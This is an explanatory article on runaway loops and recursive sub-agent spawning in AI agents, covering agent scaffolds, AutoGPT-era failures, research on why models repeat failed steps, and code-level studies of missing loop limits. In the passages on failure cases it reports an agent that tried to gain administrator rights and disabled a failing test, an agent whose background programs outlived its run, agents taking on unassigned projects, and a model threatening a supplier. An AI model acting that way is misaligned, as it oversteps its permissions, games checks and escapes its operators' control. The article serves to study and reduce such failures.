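# Runaway loops and recursive sub-agent spawning in autonomous AI agents

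## How an agent loop works and when it becomes a runaway

An AI agent is a language model joined to a program that repeatedly calls the model, carries out the actions specified in its output and feeds back the results. People use agents to write and test software, research questions on the web and do other multi-step work. A runaway loop is a failure in which this cycle keeps using resources or acting on the world without making progress, and with nothing certain to stop it. The loop may stay within one agent or spread to others, because many agents can start further agents (sub-agents) to do parts of their work, and a sub-agent may be able to start more of its own. AutoGPT, the first agent to draw a mass following, was released in March 2023, and users complained of loops within two weeks. Three years later, in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026) still found agent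 software that had no way to end a loop.

### One turn of the loop

A language model by itself only takes in text and returns text. The program around it, called the scaffold, carries out actions such as opening files and running tests. The scaffold sends the model text, reads the reply and checks it for a tool call, which is a request to do something such as run a command or query a database. Providers measure and bill the model's input and output in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. The context is all the text the model receives each time the scaffold calls it, usually including the history of the run so far. The model has no other memory of the run, so if the scaffold leaves an earlier action out of the context, the model has no record of it.

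In outline, the whole loop fits in six lines:

```
1  context = instructions + list of tools + the user's task
2  repeat:
3      reply = model(context)
4      if reply contains no tool call: show reply to user and stop
5      result = carry out the tool call
6      context = context + reply + result
```

Anthropic's documentation for its agent software describes a run in which its model, Claude, fixes a bug. Claude's first reply contains a tool call to run the program's tests, and its second contains calls to read the relevant files. The third contains calls to edit one of those files and rerun the tests, and all three tests pass. The fourth reports the fix in a sentence and contains no tool call, so the scaffold leaves the loop at line 4.

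Line 4 is the only exit in this program, and whether the program takes it depends on what the model writes. In OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the company describes the same arrangement for Codex, its coding agent: the process repeats until the model stops producing tool calls and writes a message to the user instead. (OpenAI counts everything up to that message as one turn. Here, as in Anthropic's documentation, a turn is one pass through the loop.)

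The message may be a question for the user rather than a sign that the job is done. According to GitHub's documentation, its command-line agent sends one signal when the loop ends and another when the model marks the task complete. Only the first is dependable, because the model may write a final answer without marking the task complete. GitHub adds that the agent makes no hidden model calls to check for completion. Nothing therefore reviews the model's decision, and the model can stop too early or continue after the work is finished or has become hopeless.

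Scaffolds can also end the loop in other ways. The documentation for Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, lists the normal ending, cancellation from outside, and reaching a limit on turns or tokens. In the outline above, a turn limit would change line 2 to "repeat at most 50 times". That is an effective bound, meaning a limit that is certain to end a repeated path whatever the model or its tools return. Anthropic offers optional caps on turns and dollars, and without them the loop runs until Claude finishes on its own. A cap can also stop a run too early. With a limit of two turns, the run in Anthropic's example would have ended just before the edit that fixed the bug.

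### AutoGPT and the loops of 2023

Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the Edinburgh company Significant Gravitas, published AutoGPT on GitHub on 30 March 2023, according to Fortune (2023). It was designed to take a role and some goals from a user and have OpenAI's GPT-4 work out the steps and carry them out.

Chen, who reviewed the code on behalf of the investment firm Sequoia, described the design in *Exploring Autonomous Agents* as a light layer of prompts on a loop with some memory. On each turn, the scaffold sent the model the original goal, a list of available commands, and the history of its earlier reasoning and actions, up to the token limit. The model returned its thoughts and one next command. Another model call evaluated the proposed action, and then the scaffold waited for the user.

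That pause limited how many steps the agent could take without approval. A user could approve a single step or type a number to approve that many, such as 100, and control returned to a person after those steps. Continuous mode removed the pause. AutoGPT's developers mark this mode as not recommended in the user guide and warn that the agent may "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize". They also list an option that limits the number of continuous runs, which the user has to switch on.

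Avram Piltch tried the program for Tom's Hardware in April 2023, asking it for a three-page website for an invented company. He kept the approvals on but still worried about whether the run would end, so he wrote "stop" into the goals. The run did end, after about 45 minutes and dozens of steps, and produced three poor pages. But a goal is only more text in the context, and the model may not act on it, so telling an agent to stop when it has finished does not effectively bound the loop.

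Other users had less luck. *Auto-GPT Unmasked* (Xiao, 2023), a critique from two weeks after the release, mentions several tweets about agents that looped all night. Chatterjee's *You Shouldn't Get on the AutoGPT Hype Train Yet. Here's Why* quotes a Reddit user who had to pay when tasks got stuck in a loop, and a Hacker News commenter who had wasted $10. These anecdotes establish that the loops happened, but nobody seems to have counted what share of runs ended that way.

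Xiao also calculated the cost of a step. GPT-4 could then handle 8,000 tokens at a time, at $0.03 per thousand tokens of input and $0.06 per thousand of output. A step that used all 8,000, with 6,400 tokens of input and 1,600 of output, cost $0.288, so a small task of 50 steps cost $14.40. This is closer to a maximum than an average, because the first steps of a run have little history to send. Piltch estimated that a request cost perhaps a fraction of a penny, though the agents he tried could also use the older GPT-3.5. At Xiao's price and his estimate of about ten seconds per call, a loop left alone for eight hours would make about 2,900 calls and cost up to $830. The only sum in Chatterjee's complaints is much smaller, at $10.

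People offered several explanations for the looping at the time. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, blamed the model's finite context window. Chen's account of the code shows how this could cause loops: once the history outgrew the token limit, part of it had to be dropped, and the model no longer had a record of what it had already tried. The developer Sully Omar said in Fast Company Middle East's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI* that agents "get confused" and could not tell that they had done something before and were going in a loop. Xiao pointed to the small set of commands available and to GPT-4's weakness at breaking a problem into parts that those commands could solve. Chen also saw agents halt at unexpected errors. One tried to open a tweet, was refused by the site, and did not work out that logging in might help.

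AutoGPT kept a longer record in a database, from which the scaffold fetched earlier reasoning and put it back into the context. The first two explanations are often combined as "it had no memory", which isn't quite right, because the record existed but the model received only the part that the scaffold had fetched for each call. A full context can't explain every case either. Piltch also tested BabyAGI, a similar agent that its creator, the investor Yohei Nakajima, had cut down to 105 lines of code for publication, and watched it return to topics it had covered two steps before. A gap of two steps suggests that the scaffold did not pass the history on or that the model did not use it. All of these were observers' impressions, not results from controlled tests.

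The maximum context has since grown from GPT-4's 8,000 tokens to around 1,000,000, although Willison (2026), a developer who writes about coding agents, notes that benchmarks often show better results below 200,000. Agents now commonly hand parts of a task to sub-agents when the whole task is too large to fit comfortably in the context.

### Telling a long run from a runaway

How long a loop runs is, by itself, a poor sign of whether it has become a runaway. Fortune (2026) described Karpathy's autoresearch, a system in which a single agent keeps improving one piece of code along a single path. The agent repeatedly changes the code and measures the result. Karpathy suggested that the approach would suit any metric that is reasonably efficient to evaluate. The passes look much alike, but the score shows whether they have improved the code.

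Piltch asked BabyAGI for five Windows how-to articles. The agent drew up a list and wrote the first article, then replaced the list and started again at number one. It continued without asking permission between steps until he pressed Ctrl+C. Each step looked like work because it produced a plan or an article. Only someone who compared the steps with the original request could see that the agent was making no progress. Piltch thought that if he had not stopped it, it would probably have continued until it used all the credit in his OpenAI account.

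A run is therefore a runaway when it has stopped making progress and no effective bound covers it. Hou and colleagues base their definition on the second condition: the failure is a feedback path that repeatedly triggers costly actions, or actions that keep enlarging the stored history, with no effective stopping bound. They distinguish this from legitimate iteration, which they regard as normal in agents, and exclude cases where an agent fails to make progress in a way that its code does not reveal. This definition suits their purpose of finding faulty programs by reading source code, since a program can have the fault for years without anyone seeing it run away.

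Under their definition, an exit that the model controls, like line 4 of the outline, does not count as a bound, because the model may never take it. A limit on the wrong loop doesn't count either. Suppose one agent writes a draft in at most ten turns and an evaluator sends the draft back whenever it isn't good enough. The ten-turn cap ends each attempt but doesn't limit the number of attempts.

An agent can meet one half of the definition without meeting the other. For example, an agent that improves a program overnight with no limit set is not a runaway while the score is still rising. It becomes one when it keeps trying after the improvements stop, even though nothing in the scaffold has changed.

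### Chains and trees

A runaway can take two forms. In a chain, one agent repeats itself, with each turn following from the last. BabyAGI formed a chain when it rewrote its lists, as does a program that retries a request every time the request fails. Two agents that pass messages back and forth also form a chain, because the number of agents stays at two however long they continue. Nakajima had such an exchange in mind as a promising design when he told Fast Company's reporter in 2023 that two copies of ChatGPT "could talk forever given the right guidance".

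In a tree, agents start other agents. AutoGPT already had a command for this, and Piltch saw his agent plan to use it to delegate writing the web pages. Xiao considered the mechanism immature and suggested letting agents run at the same time without holding each other up. Running at the same time also makes a tree harder to contain. A chain makes one call after another, so it can go no faster than the model replies. If one agent starts three and each of those starts three more, thirteen agents may be at work at once. A limit of 50 turns per agent is certain to end a chain, but in a tree every new agent starts its own count from zero, so the limit doesn't cap the number of agents. Any agent in a tree can also get caught in a chain of its own.

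Whatever its shape, a runaway costs money because the provider bills for every call. A looping agent also occupies the model service and can use up an outside tool's request limit, at which point other work that depends on that tool has to wait or fail.

The third is repeated action on the world, where the outcome depends on the action. Some actions are idempotent, meaning that repeating them has the same effect as doing them once. For example, an agent that sets a customer's address to the same value two hundred times leaves one correct address. But if it opens a support ticket each time instead, it creates two hundred tickets that remain after somebody stops the agent.

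Runaway loops can start without an attacker, but an attacker can also cause one. Hou and colleagues assume an outsider who can only send the agent ordinary input, such as a document, a web address or a bug report. If that input reliably causes an error and the agent retries after errors, one message may be enough to start the loop.

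## Why a model keeps repeating a step that does not work

When a step fails, the scaffold adds the failure to the context and calls the model again. The model often repeats the step instead of trying something else, waiting or giving up. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) tested Google's Gemini-3-Flash on two sets of questions. The model called the same tool more than once with identical arguments in 30–45% of tasks when it chose one step at a time, but in 1.9% and 5.9% when it planned the steps in advance. On one of the sets, the figure for choosing one step at a time rose to 66.9% when the search tool returned only its top result.

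Repetition isn't always a fault. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) found repeated steps in 71% of one model's successful runs and 59% of its failed ones. *DeLoop* (2026) defines a loop more narrowly, as a repeated tool call that returns the same result. Even this definition would include an agent that checks a slow download twice and finds it unfinished both times.

Researchers have proposed several causes, either in the model or in its input, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

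### Failed attempts that make another likely

Language models learn largely by predicting what text comes next, so a context full of mistakes can make another mistake more likely. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call this self-conditioning. They tested it with a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave the model a dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

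All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best performer in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors by turn 15. Some decline is expected even at constant accuracy, because if each step succeeds with a fixed probability p, t steps in a row succeed with probability p^t. This probability falls to one half after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. But the accuracy of individual turns also fell as the run went on, which a fixed p can't explain.

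The fall could have come from the growing length of the context or from the mistakes building up in it. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, the largest models stayed nearly perfect, so length alone had little effect on them. Their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose.

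Qwen3 models with "thinking" switched on, which write out their reasoning before they answer, were the exception. Their accuracy held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have steered these models towards success rather than continuing the pattern. They also note that the models' reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers.

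The difficulty of each step matters. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a counter that only had to go up by one stayed correct where the running total had failed. Because the running-total task is artificial, Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures from three more realistic agent benchmarks. They judged that roughly 20% of the failures in GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks described in text) resembled self-conditioning. One WebShop agent kept rewording its search in an endless loop. These shares are rough, because whether a step in such a task was correct is often a matter of opinion.

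A model can also make a new mistake on every turn, so self-conditioning doesn't by itself explain exact repeats. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured those directly in six small models. The measure compares how likely the model is to write a call before the attempt with how likely it is afterwards, when the context records that the call failed:

```
corrective gain = log P(call | context before the attempt)
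                - log P(call | context + failed call + error message)
```

A positive gain means the record of the failure makes a repeat less likely, as developers intend. Gumaan found a negative gain in all six models. Among a fixed set of four candidate calls, the probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it.

To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with an acknowledgement that didn't indicate success or failure. The presence of the call's text alone accounted for 83% of the effect, so the error message made little difference. Adding an instruction not to repeat the call didn't reduce the effect, but replacing the call's exact text with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of it.

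The largest of these models had 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), while Kimi K2, which Sinha tested, has about 1 trillion. Gumaan also found that the copying effect weakened as models grew, so these effect sizes probably don't apply to the strongest models. The Gemini-3-Flash counts show that exact repeats still occur in a commercial model, but those repeats may have a different cause.

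### Attempts that drop out of the history

In 2023, people blamed AutoGPT's loops on histories that were too long for the context window. One of Gumaan's experiments supports part of that explanation. The scaffold deleted the failed attempt and let the model retry from a clean context. Exact repeats became 2.6 times as common, and the model did not complete more tasks. Deleting the attempt restores the context that produced it, so a model that always picks the most likely text will write the same call again.

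Sinha and colleagues seem to have found the reverse, since accuracy on the running total improved when they kept only the most recent turns. But each turn of their task brings a new word, and the model needs only the latest total from earlier turns, so dropping old turns removes mistakes without losing anything it needs. An agent that retries a failed command gets no such new input, so it needs some record of the failure, though preferably not the exact text of the call.

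If a model repeats an action because its context hasn't changed, adding noise to that context might help. *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) reports that a model solving a physical puzzle had fewer repetitive sequences and more successes when its observations were moderately noisy. Across the trials, loops and success had a correlation of −0.69. These results don't prove that the noise broke the loops.

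A lost record explains much less about how agents collapse in long runs. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had models run a simulated vending machine for up to 2,000 messages. The agent started with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It ordered goods from suppliers by email and used a sub-agent to stock the machine and collect the cash. The agent received the last 30,000 tokens of its history and could also save notes.

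Every model had runs that failed, and forgetting does not appear to be the cause. If it were, sales should have stopped at about the time the history outgrew those 30,000 tokens, but the two dates had a correlation of only 0.167 across nine models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling 51 days after its memory filled, on average, and Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped 86 days before. GPT-4o mini also did better with 10,000 tokens of history than with 60,000.

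### Errors that seem to call for another try

Most of the collapses in Vending-Bench began with one small misunderstanding. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and on the morning of that day the model told the sub-agent to stock the machine. If the goods were due later in the day, the sub-agent reported an error. The agent only had to wait, or check the stock again.

Claude 3.5 Haiku checked once and concluded that the supplier had kept the money. It then emailed the supplier every day, threatening legal action with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second. In one of its runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that its business had closed, saw that it was still being charged the daily fee, and tried to report a cybercrime to the FBI. In these runs, the agent repeated itself because it held a false belief about what the error meant and never went back to check it. *Beyond pass@1*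 (2026) describes such a "meltdown" as a change from coherent but mistaken behaviour to incoherent looping, and detects it from how varied the agent's recent tool calls are.

Some errors go away on a second try, and an agent has to tell them from errors that won't. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested more recent models on this. They took 102 software repair tasks that an agent could solve and damaged the working environment in twelve ways. Two of the faults cleared after one or two retries, six needed outside help, and the other four blocked the tests or removed the bug that the agent was supposed to fix. To pass, an agent had to keep trying when a fault was temporary but give up when it needed outside help.

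In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix a bug in files that only an administrator could change. By the fifth step, the system had rejected its edit, displayed the files' owner, and rejected its attempt to change their permissions. The agent kept retrying the edit, tried to gain administrator rights, disabled the failing test, and stopped only when it reached its step limit.

The researchers marked the point in each run at which the agent had enough evidence to conclude that it was stuck. On average, this came after seven or eight steps of an 80-step budget. When the fault needed outside help, agents reached that point in 98.6% of runs, yet they used up the whole budget in 33.5%. The researchers knew what the fault was when they set the rules for enough evidence, so an agent might reasonably make a few more checks, but dozens more are harder to justify. Unclear error messages may explain some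 retries, but the agents in these runs failed to act on evidence they already had.

### No clear test of when the task is finished

In the basic loop, the model ends the run by writing a reply without a tool call, so it has to recognise that the work is done. In 2025 Cemri and colleagues published MAST, a list of ways multi-agent systems fail, which includes repeating steps and not knowing when to stop. *Think Locally, Explain Globally*, which uses the list, gives a prevalence of 15.7% for repeated steps and 12.4% for not knowing when to stop. *LifelongAgentBench* (2025) describes an example of not knowing when to stop, in which agents carry out several operations but never submit the final answer, and so reach the task's limit.

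How well an agent recognises that a task is finished depends partly on the request. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents misbehave. The agents had their own email accounts, files and chat channels. One researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep checking its files until they stopped changing. Ash waited about three minutes, found the files stable and stopped.

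The researcher then asked Ash to write the time of each check into the file it was monitoring, so that every check would change the file. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition, which kept running after it reported "Setup Complete!" and ended its own run.

A model can also keep repeating a step because the scaffold does not let it finish. In o3-mini's worst Vending-Bench run, the model began to say in ordinary prose that it would use a tool, instead of calling the tool in the required format. A basic scaffold would have ended the run at the first such reply. Vending-Bench's scaffold instead sent a reminder to continue the mission, and the exchange went on for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the same reminder after it wrote "This is my final response", and its run continued for almost 700 more messages.

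Chen and colleagues gave agents a tool that ends the run and sends a person a description of the problem. This cut the share of runs that used up the budget from 34.0% to 6.7%. The agents could already end a run and mark the result as unverified, but the new tool's instructions made clear that leaving a task unfinished was acceptable. The improvement was large for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 but close to zero for Qwen3-Coder-30B, which hardly ever used the tool. A few agents also asked for help with faults that would have cleared without it.

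### Costs that the model does not see

In the basic loop, the context includes no running total of tokens or money spent, so each call looks like a small expense, even the three-hundredth. Running the same agent with and without that total in its context would test this directly.

Backlund and Petersson came closest to such a test when they varied the vending machine's daily fee for GPT-4o mini. Removing the fee did not raise sales, and the agent seemed to get stuck in loops of waiting for the next day. Raising the fee from $2 to $5 didn't help either, and every run at that fee ended before day 100. This is weak evidence about awareness of cost because there were five runs per setting, the results varied widely, and the imaginary business was charged the fee, which was not the price of running the model.

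An agent may know that a process wastes resources and still not stop it. When the researcher asked Ash what would happen if it monitored ten files the same way, Ash correctly listed "Resource waste" among the problems. But it left the two background programs running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

### Conversations between agents that do not end

Two agents can keep restarting each other even when each stops properly. Suppose agent A answers a message, and its scaffold ends the run because the reply contains no tool call. If that reply goes to agent B, it starts a run there. B answers and stops, and its answer starts A again. A limit on turns per run may never take effect, because each run can be a single turn long.

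Shapira and colleagues first thought they had caused such a loop by accident, and the agents' owner panicked and shut one of them down. But a person had been prompting the agents every few messages to write more. The team then tried to produce a real loop.

On their first try with two agents, the researchers asked Ash to compare notes with Flux. Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began to post its source code for comparison. It realized its mistake after about six minutes and ended the conversation. On the next try, a researcher told both agents to respond to every message from the other with their thoughts and a follow-up question. That exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The agents also took on a project nobody had given them, a protocol for coordinating with each other.

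The two agents in the nine-day exchange did carry on with no end point, but both were following an instruction that guaranteed another reply, and the pair without that instruction stopped. The exchange therefore doesn't show that agents left to themselves tend to do this. It was also slow, using fewer than 7,000 tokens a day. Shapira and colleagues note that someone who did not own the agents started it, so an outsider could use the same method to waste an owner's resources. They also cite Cemri and colleagues, who found circular exchanges and token-consuming spirals across seven frameworks for running several agents.

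An agent may be unable to leave such an exchange even after saying it will. When a researcher pressed Ash over a breach of privacy, it announced "I'm done responding" more than a dozen times, but it replied again whenever somebody new addressed it. A better model would have had the same problem, because Ash had no way to block incoming messages and each one started another run.

### Will better models end the problem?

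Several of these causes affect newer models less. Thinking removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models, and it also lets a model do far more before it makes a mistake. When Sinha and colleagues put many words of the running-total task into a single turn, large models that answered directly handled at most six words, while GPT-5 with thinking handled 2,176.

However, reasoning has also introduced loops in which a model repeats itself within a single reply, before making any tool call. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested openly available reasoning models on problems from AIME, an American school mathematics contest. They counted a reply as looping if one passage appeared at least twenty times. When set to always choose the most likely next token, a 1.5-billion-parameter model looped in 76% of replies and a 32-billion-parameter model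 from the same family in 37%.

One proposed explanation for the repetition is how models learn. Suppose the training examples take the useful next step 70% of the time and go back to the start 30% of the time. If the model can't tell the useful step from four others that look equally plausible, it divides the 70% among all five and gives each 14%. Going back is then the most probable choice, at 30%, so a model that always picks the most probable step goes back every time. Adding randomness breaks many loops, but the model still gives the useful step too little probability and takes longer than it should.

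In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built 700 problems designed to provoke loops. One open 7-billion-parameter model looped on 62% of them, compared with 4.7% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both with thinking on. On AIME problems, neither Claude nor Gemini looped. But thinking didn't always reduce looping, since DeepSeek's reasoning model looped more often than its ordinary chat model (12.3% against 8.3%). Duan and colleagues also found no clear relation between a model's size and its tendency to loop, whereas Pipis and colleagues found that larger models looped less.

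Both studies suggest that models loop more often on harder problems. The smallest OpenThinker model that Pipis and colleagues tested looped on 51% of the harder AIME problems and 13% of the easier ones. They conjecture that some problems may be hard enough to make any model loop. If so, better models would still loop on harder tasks, and people will give them harder tasks.

Being good at finishing tasks also doesn't seem to make a model good at judging when to stop. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 leading models on 263 pairs of similar tasks. The agent should act in one task of each pair and hold back in the other, for instance because information is missing. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, accuracy was 21 percentage points higher on the tasks that called for action.

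Developers have good reason to want agents to persist. One of Shapira's agents worked through fixes for hours and then set up an email service on its own. In a Vending-Bench run, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that its business had failed, produced more than 800 messages of little use, then found that its goods had arrived and resumed selling. A rule that stopped agents after a long period without progress would have ended that run too early.

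Chen and colleagues attribute over-persistence to training that rewards completion. Coding agents learn partly from rewards for code that passes the tests. If a failed run earns no reward regardless of its length, another attempt can't lower the reward and might raise it, so the model has no reason to learn to avoid wasted attempts. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by comparing models trained with and without such rewards.

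Training could also reduce loops. *DeLoop* looks for runs in which an agent repeated a call and later found a way out, and trains the model to prefer the later action. It cites RAGEN, which found that training by reward over many turns can trap agents in repetitive reasoning, so more of the usual training won't necessarily help. Chen and colleagues instead changed the scaffold for Qwen3-Coder-30B, the model that ignored the tool for asking for help. They added a monitor that prompted the agent to review its remaining work once the evidence showed that it was stuck. After they repaired the environment, the agent succeeded at 21.8% of tasks with the monitor and 7.6% without it.

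## Loops and retries that the code never limits

A model can keep repeating a failed step only if the code around it allows it to. That code often contains an exit from the loop, but the program takes it only if the model or a tool returns the right result. In July 2026, Hou and colleagues published a search of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could end only in this way.

### An exit that depends on the model

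Their main example comes from bisheng, a project on GitHub. One of its functions sends requests to models from Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models. Simplified, the function works like this:

```
1  finish_reason = none
2  while finish_reason is none or "tool_calls":
3      reply = model(messages)
4      finish_reason = the label on the reply
5      for each tool call in the reply:
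6          if it is a web search:
7              add the reply and a tool message to messages
8          else: leave the inner loop
9  return reply
```

Line 1 leaves the stop reason empty so that the test on line 2 passes the first time. Line 3 sends the message history to the model. Line 4 reads the label that gives the reason the model stopped writing, which is "tool_calls" if it stopped to request a tool. For each web search, lines 6 and 7 add the reply and a tool message to the history. The program then returns to line 2, where the label is still "tool_calls", and sends the longer history to the model. When the model writes an ordinary answer, the label changes and the function returns the reply.

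A developer who tests this function will probably see it work, because models usually stop searching. But the function doesn't count passes or check the time. If the model keeps returning search requests, the function keeps calling the model, and each call sends more text than the last.

Line 8 exits only the inner loop that starts on line 5. If the model's first tool call is for something other than a web search, the function adds nothing to the history and goes back to line 2 with the label unchanged. The model then receives exactly the same messages again, which made exact repeats more common in Gumaan's experiments.

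A counter on line 2 that allowed at most ten passes would fix the function. A turn limit elsewhere in the agent might not stop the loop, because the rest of the program treats the whole function as a single model call. An agent limited to 20 turns would count one turn each time it used the function, however many model calls the function made.

*$\lambda_A$* (Liu, 2026) describes agents in a formal language and gives a computer-checked proof that a loop capped at n steps ends within n steps, whatever the model writes. The proof assumes that every model call and tool call ends. The bisheng function is a model call that may not end, so capping the steps around it does not guarantee that the loop ends.

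### Searching source code for missing limits

Searching the code for loop statements would miss many of these faults, because agent frameworks (toolkits for building agents) can create a loop without one. In LangChain's LangGraph framework, a developer describes an agent as a graph whose nodes are steps and whose edges determine which step comes next. An edge from step A to step B and another from B to A form a loop, even though neither line of code looks like one.

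Hou and colleagues therefore built IAL-Scan (IAL stands for "infinite agentic loop"), a tool that reconstructs the paths a program can take. It reads a project's Python files and records where the program decides whether to continue, which calls cost money, which updates add to the history, and any exits and limits. It also adds the connections that frameworks make in the background, for example when a developer registers a tool in one file and the framework runs it from another.

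The tool builds a graph from these records and looks for groups of nodes where every node can be reached from every other. Execution can repeat only inside such a group, or at a node that leads back to itself. The search ignores exits and limits at this stage, because a possible exit doesn't remove the cycle.

The tool then works out what controls whether each cycle continues, such as a fixed count, the model's output, a tool's result or an error. Finally, it checks whether a limit applies to the cycle. The limit can come from the code, a settings file or the framework's defaults, but it doesn't count if the developer has disabled it or the repeated path bypasses it. In bisheng, the tool finds the outer loop, records that its exit depends on the model, finds no limit, and reports the loop.

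This produced 340 candidates across 264 projects. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then filtered out candidates that had a firm limit or weren't agent loops, which left 74 alerts. The researchers read the code behind each alert and confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects. The other six loops had limits in places where the tool couldn't easily recognise them, such as in a counter outside the loop body.

| What repeats without a limit | Failures | Share | Projects |
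|---|---|---|---|
| Retries after an error or rejected output | 17 | 25.0% | 10 |
| Tool calls | 16 | 23.5% | 11 |
| Conversation between agents | 14 | 20.6% | 13 |
| A cycle of workflow steps | 9 | 13.2% | 8 |
| Messages that re-enter the loop | 7 | 10.3% | 2 |
| Agent runs, delegation or evaluation | 5 | 7.4% | 4 |

LangGraph and AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for conversations between agents, account for 45 of the 68. Both let developers create cycles without writing a visible loop.

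By definition, all 68 failures lacked a strong limit. Most also had other causes, and these overlap. A tool's result controlled the retries in 28 failures (41.2%), and the model controlled when the loop ended in 26 (38.2%). The code had no exit in 23 (33.8%), a workflow cycle had no verified limit in 21 (30.9%), the history grew on each pass in 19 (27.9%), and a tool led back into the agent in 17 (25.0%).

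Some of the loops began as attempts to handle errors. LiteRAG, one of the 47 projects, requests a plan from a model and repeats the request until it can parse the reply. The code catches and ignores parsing errors, and when it rejects a plan, it sets its "success" marker back to false. In both cases it sends the request again, with no limit on attempts, time or tokens.

A virtual assistant that NVIDIA published handles empty replies in a similar way. If the model returns neither text nor a tool call, the code adds the message "Respond with a real output" to the history and tries again. One more call is usually enough, but if the model keeps returning nothing, the history fills with copies of that message. Vending-Bench's scaffold similarly kept reminding a model to continue its mission.

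### What the low count means

The 47 projects are 0.7% of those searched. The researchers confirmed by reading code that these programs could run away, so the count doesn't show how often any of them did. It also leaves out loops that have a limit but run uselessly until they reach it.

The true share of projects with a missing limit is probably higher. To find failures that IAL-Scan had missed, Hou and colleagues ran two other checks on the 264 projects with candidates. One used Codex, and the other gave GPT-5.5 the files one at a time. These checks flagged 239 more places in the code, seven of which were real failures. The seven included hand-written tool loops and conversations between agents with no effective turn limit.

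Seven is a minimum, because the checks were unreliable. Codex found only 50 of the 68 known failures and timed out or hit an error in 75 projects, and the file-by-file check found 23. The researchers also didn't run these checks on the other 6,285 projects, where IAL-Scan had found no candidates. The filter's results varied too, with two repeat runs keeping only 64 and 60 of the 68. The tool handles only Python and eight frameworks.

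Framework defaults may explain much of the low count. A project whose developers never thought about limits still passes if its framework sets a limit by default. Hou and colleagues don't report how many projects passed this way, so it's unclear whether the low count reflects careful developers or framework defaults.

At the opposite extreme, Liu found that 94.1% of 835 agent configurations from GitHub were "structurally incomplete", for example because they listed no tool for ending the run. But the Python code or the framework often supplies what a configuration file leaves out. Liu estimates that 54% of the checker's warnings were correct when it read only the configuration files, rising to 96–100% in samples where it also read the code. So the 94.1% largely measures how often developers put the stopping rule outside the configuration file.

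### Framework limits and how they fail

Most frameworks offer some kind of cap. OpenAI's toolkit for building agents lets developers set a maximum number of turns. According to OpenAI's *Running agents*, the program raises an error when a run exceeds this limit, unless developers have it return a prepared message instead. LangGraph has a similar "recursion limit", which defaults to 25 according to LangChain's documentation.

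A cap fails most simply when nobody sets it, and every cap in Strands Agents' *strands.types.agent* is optional. Developers can also turn off a default cap. LangChain's AgentExecutor, which runs an agent's loop, stops after 15 steps by default, but according to LangChain's *max_iterations*, setting the limit to "None" could lead to an infinite loop.

A cap may also count something other than what the developer expects. LangGraph counts "super-steps", and nodes that run in parallel share one. On LangChain's forum, nirgi, in *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, described a run that made 17 model calls and 60 tool calls but stayed under a limit of 50. Another user explained that each model call takes one super-step and each round of tool calls takes one, however many calls the round contains, so the run had used about 34. TanStack's *maxIterations*, for another toolkit,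 likewise says that its cap covers model turns and that a single turn can make many tool calls.

The same LangGraph limit can also allow fewer turns than expected. A limit of 50 allows 25 model calls in a plain agent. If the developer adds one processing step before each model call and one after, that limit allows only 12.

When a cap stops useful work, developers have a reason to raise it. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer complained of losing the agent's output whenever a run hit the turn limit. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* tells developers who reach the limit to check for an infinite loop, but says a complex graph may need a higher limit and gives 1,000 as an example. That limit still bounds the run if every step ends, but a plain agent could make 500 model calls before reaching it.

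Even a sensible limit may not take effect if several parts of the software can set it. In *I had set recursion_limit=100, but got error “Recursion limit of 25 reached*, a developer reported on LangChain's forum that the program still stopped at 25. Another user suspected that a later setting had overwritten the value, but the developer couldn't find one. The limit can also end up higher than the developer intended. LangChain's *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR* describes a rule that rejects any value below 25, such as 10, and uses the next available setting or the default instead.

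A cap on an inner loop does not limit the total if an outer loop restarts the agent whenever it fails. This problem is harder to notice because the cap works on every run. Strands Agents' caps cover one call to the agent, and the counts start again at the next call. A freeCodeCamp tutorial has the same weakness. Its code correctly checks a turn limit and a token limit before every model call, but both counts return to zero each time the program starts the loop.

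Developers have reasons to write such outer loops. In *Gracefully handling GraphRecursionError from subgraphs so the parent agent can retry*, a developer asks how a parent agent can retry a limited number of times when an agent inside it reaches the recursion limit. This would be safe, because an inner agent limited to 25 super-steps per attempt could take at most 75 in three attempts.

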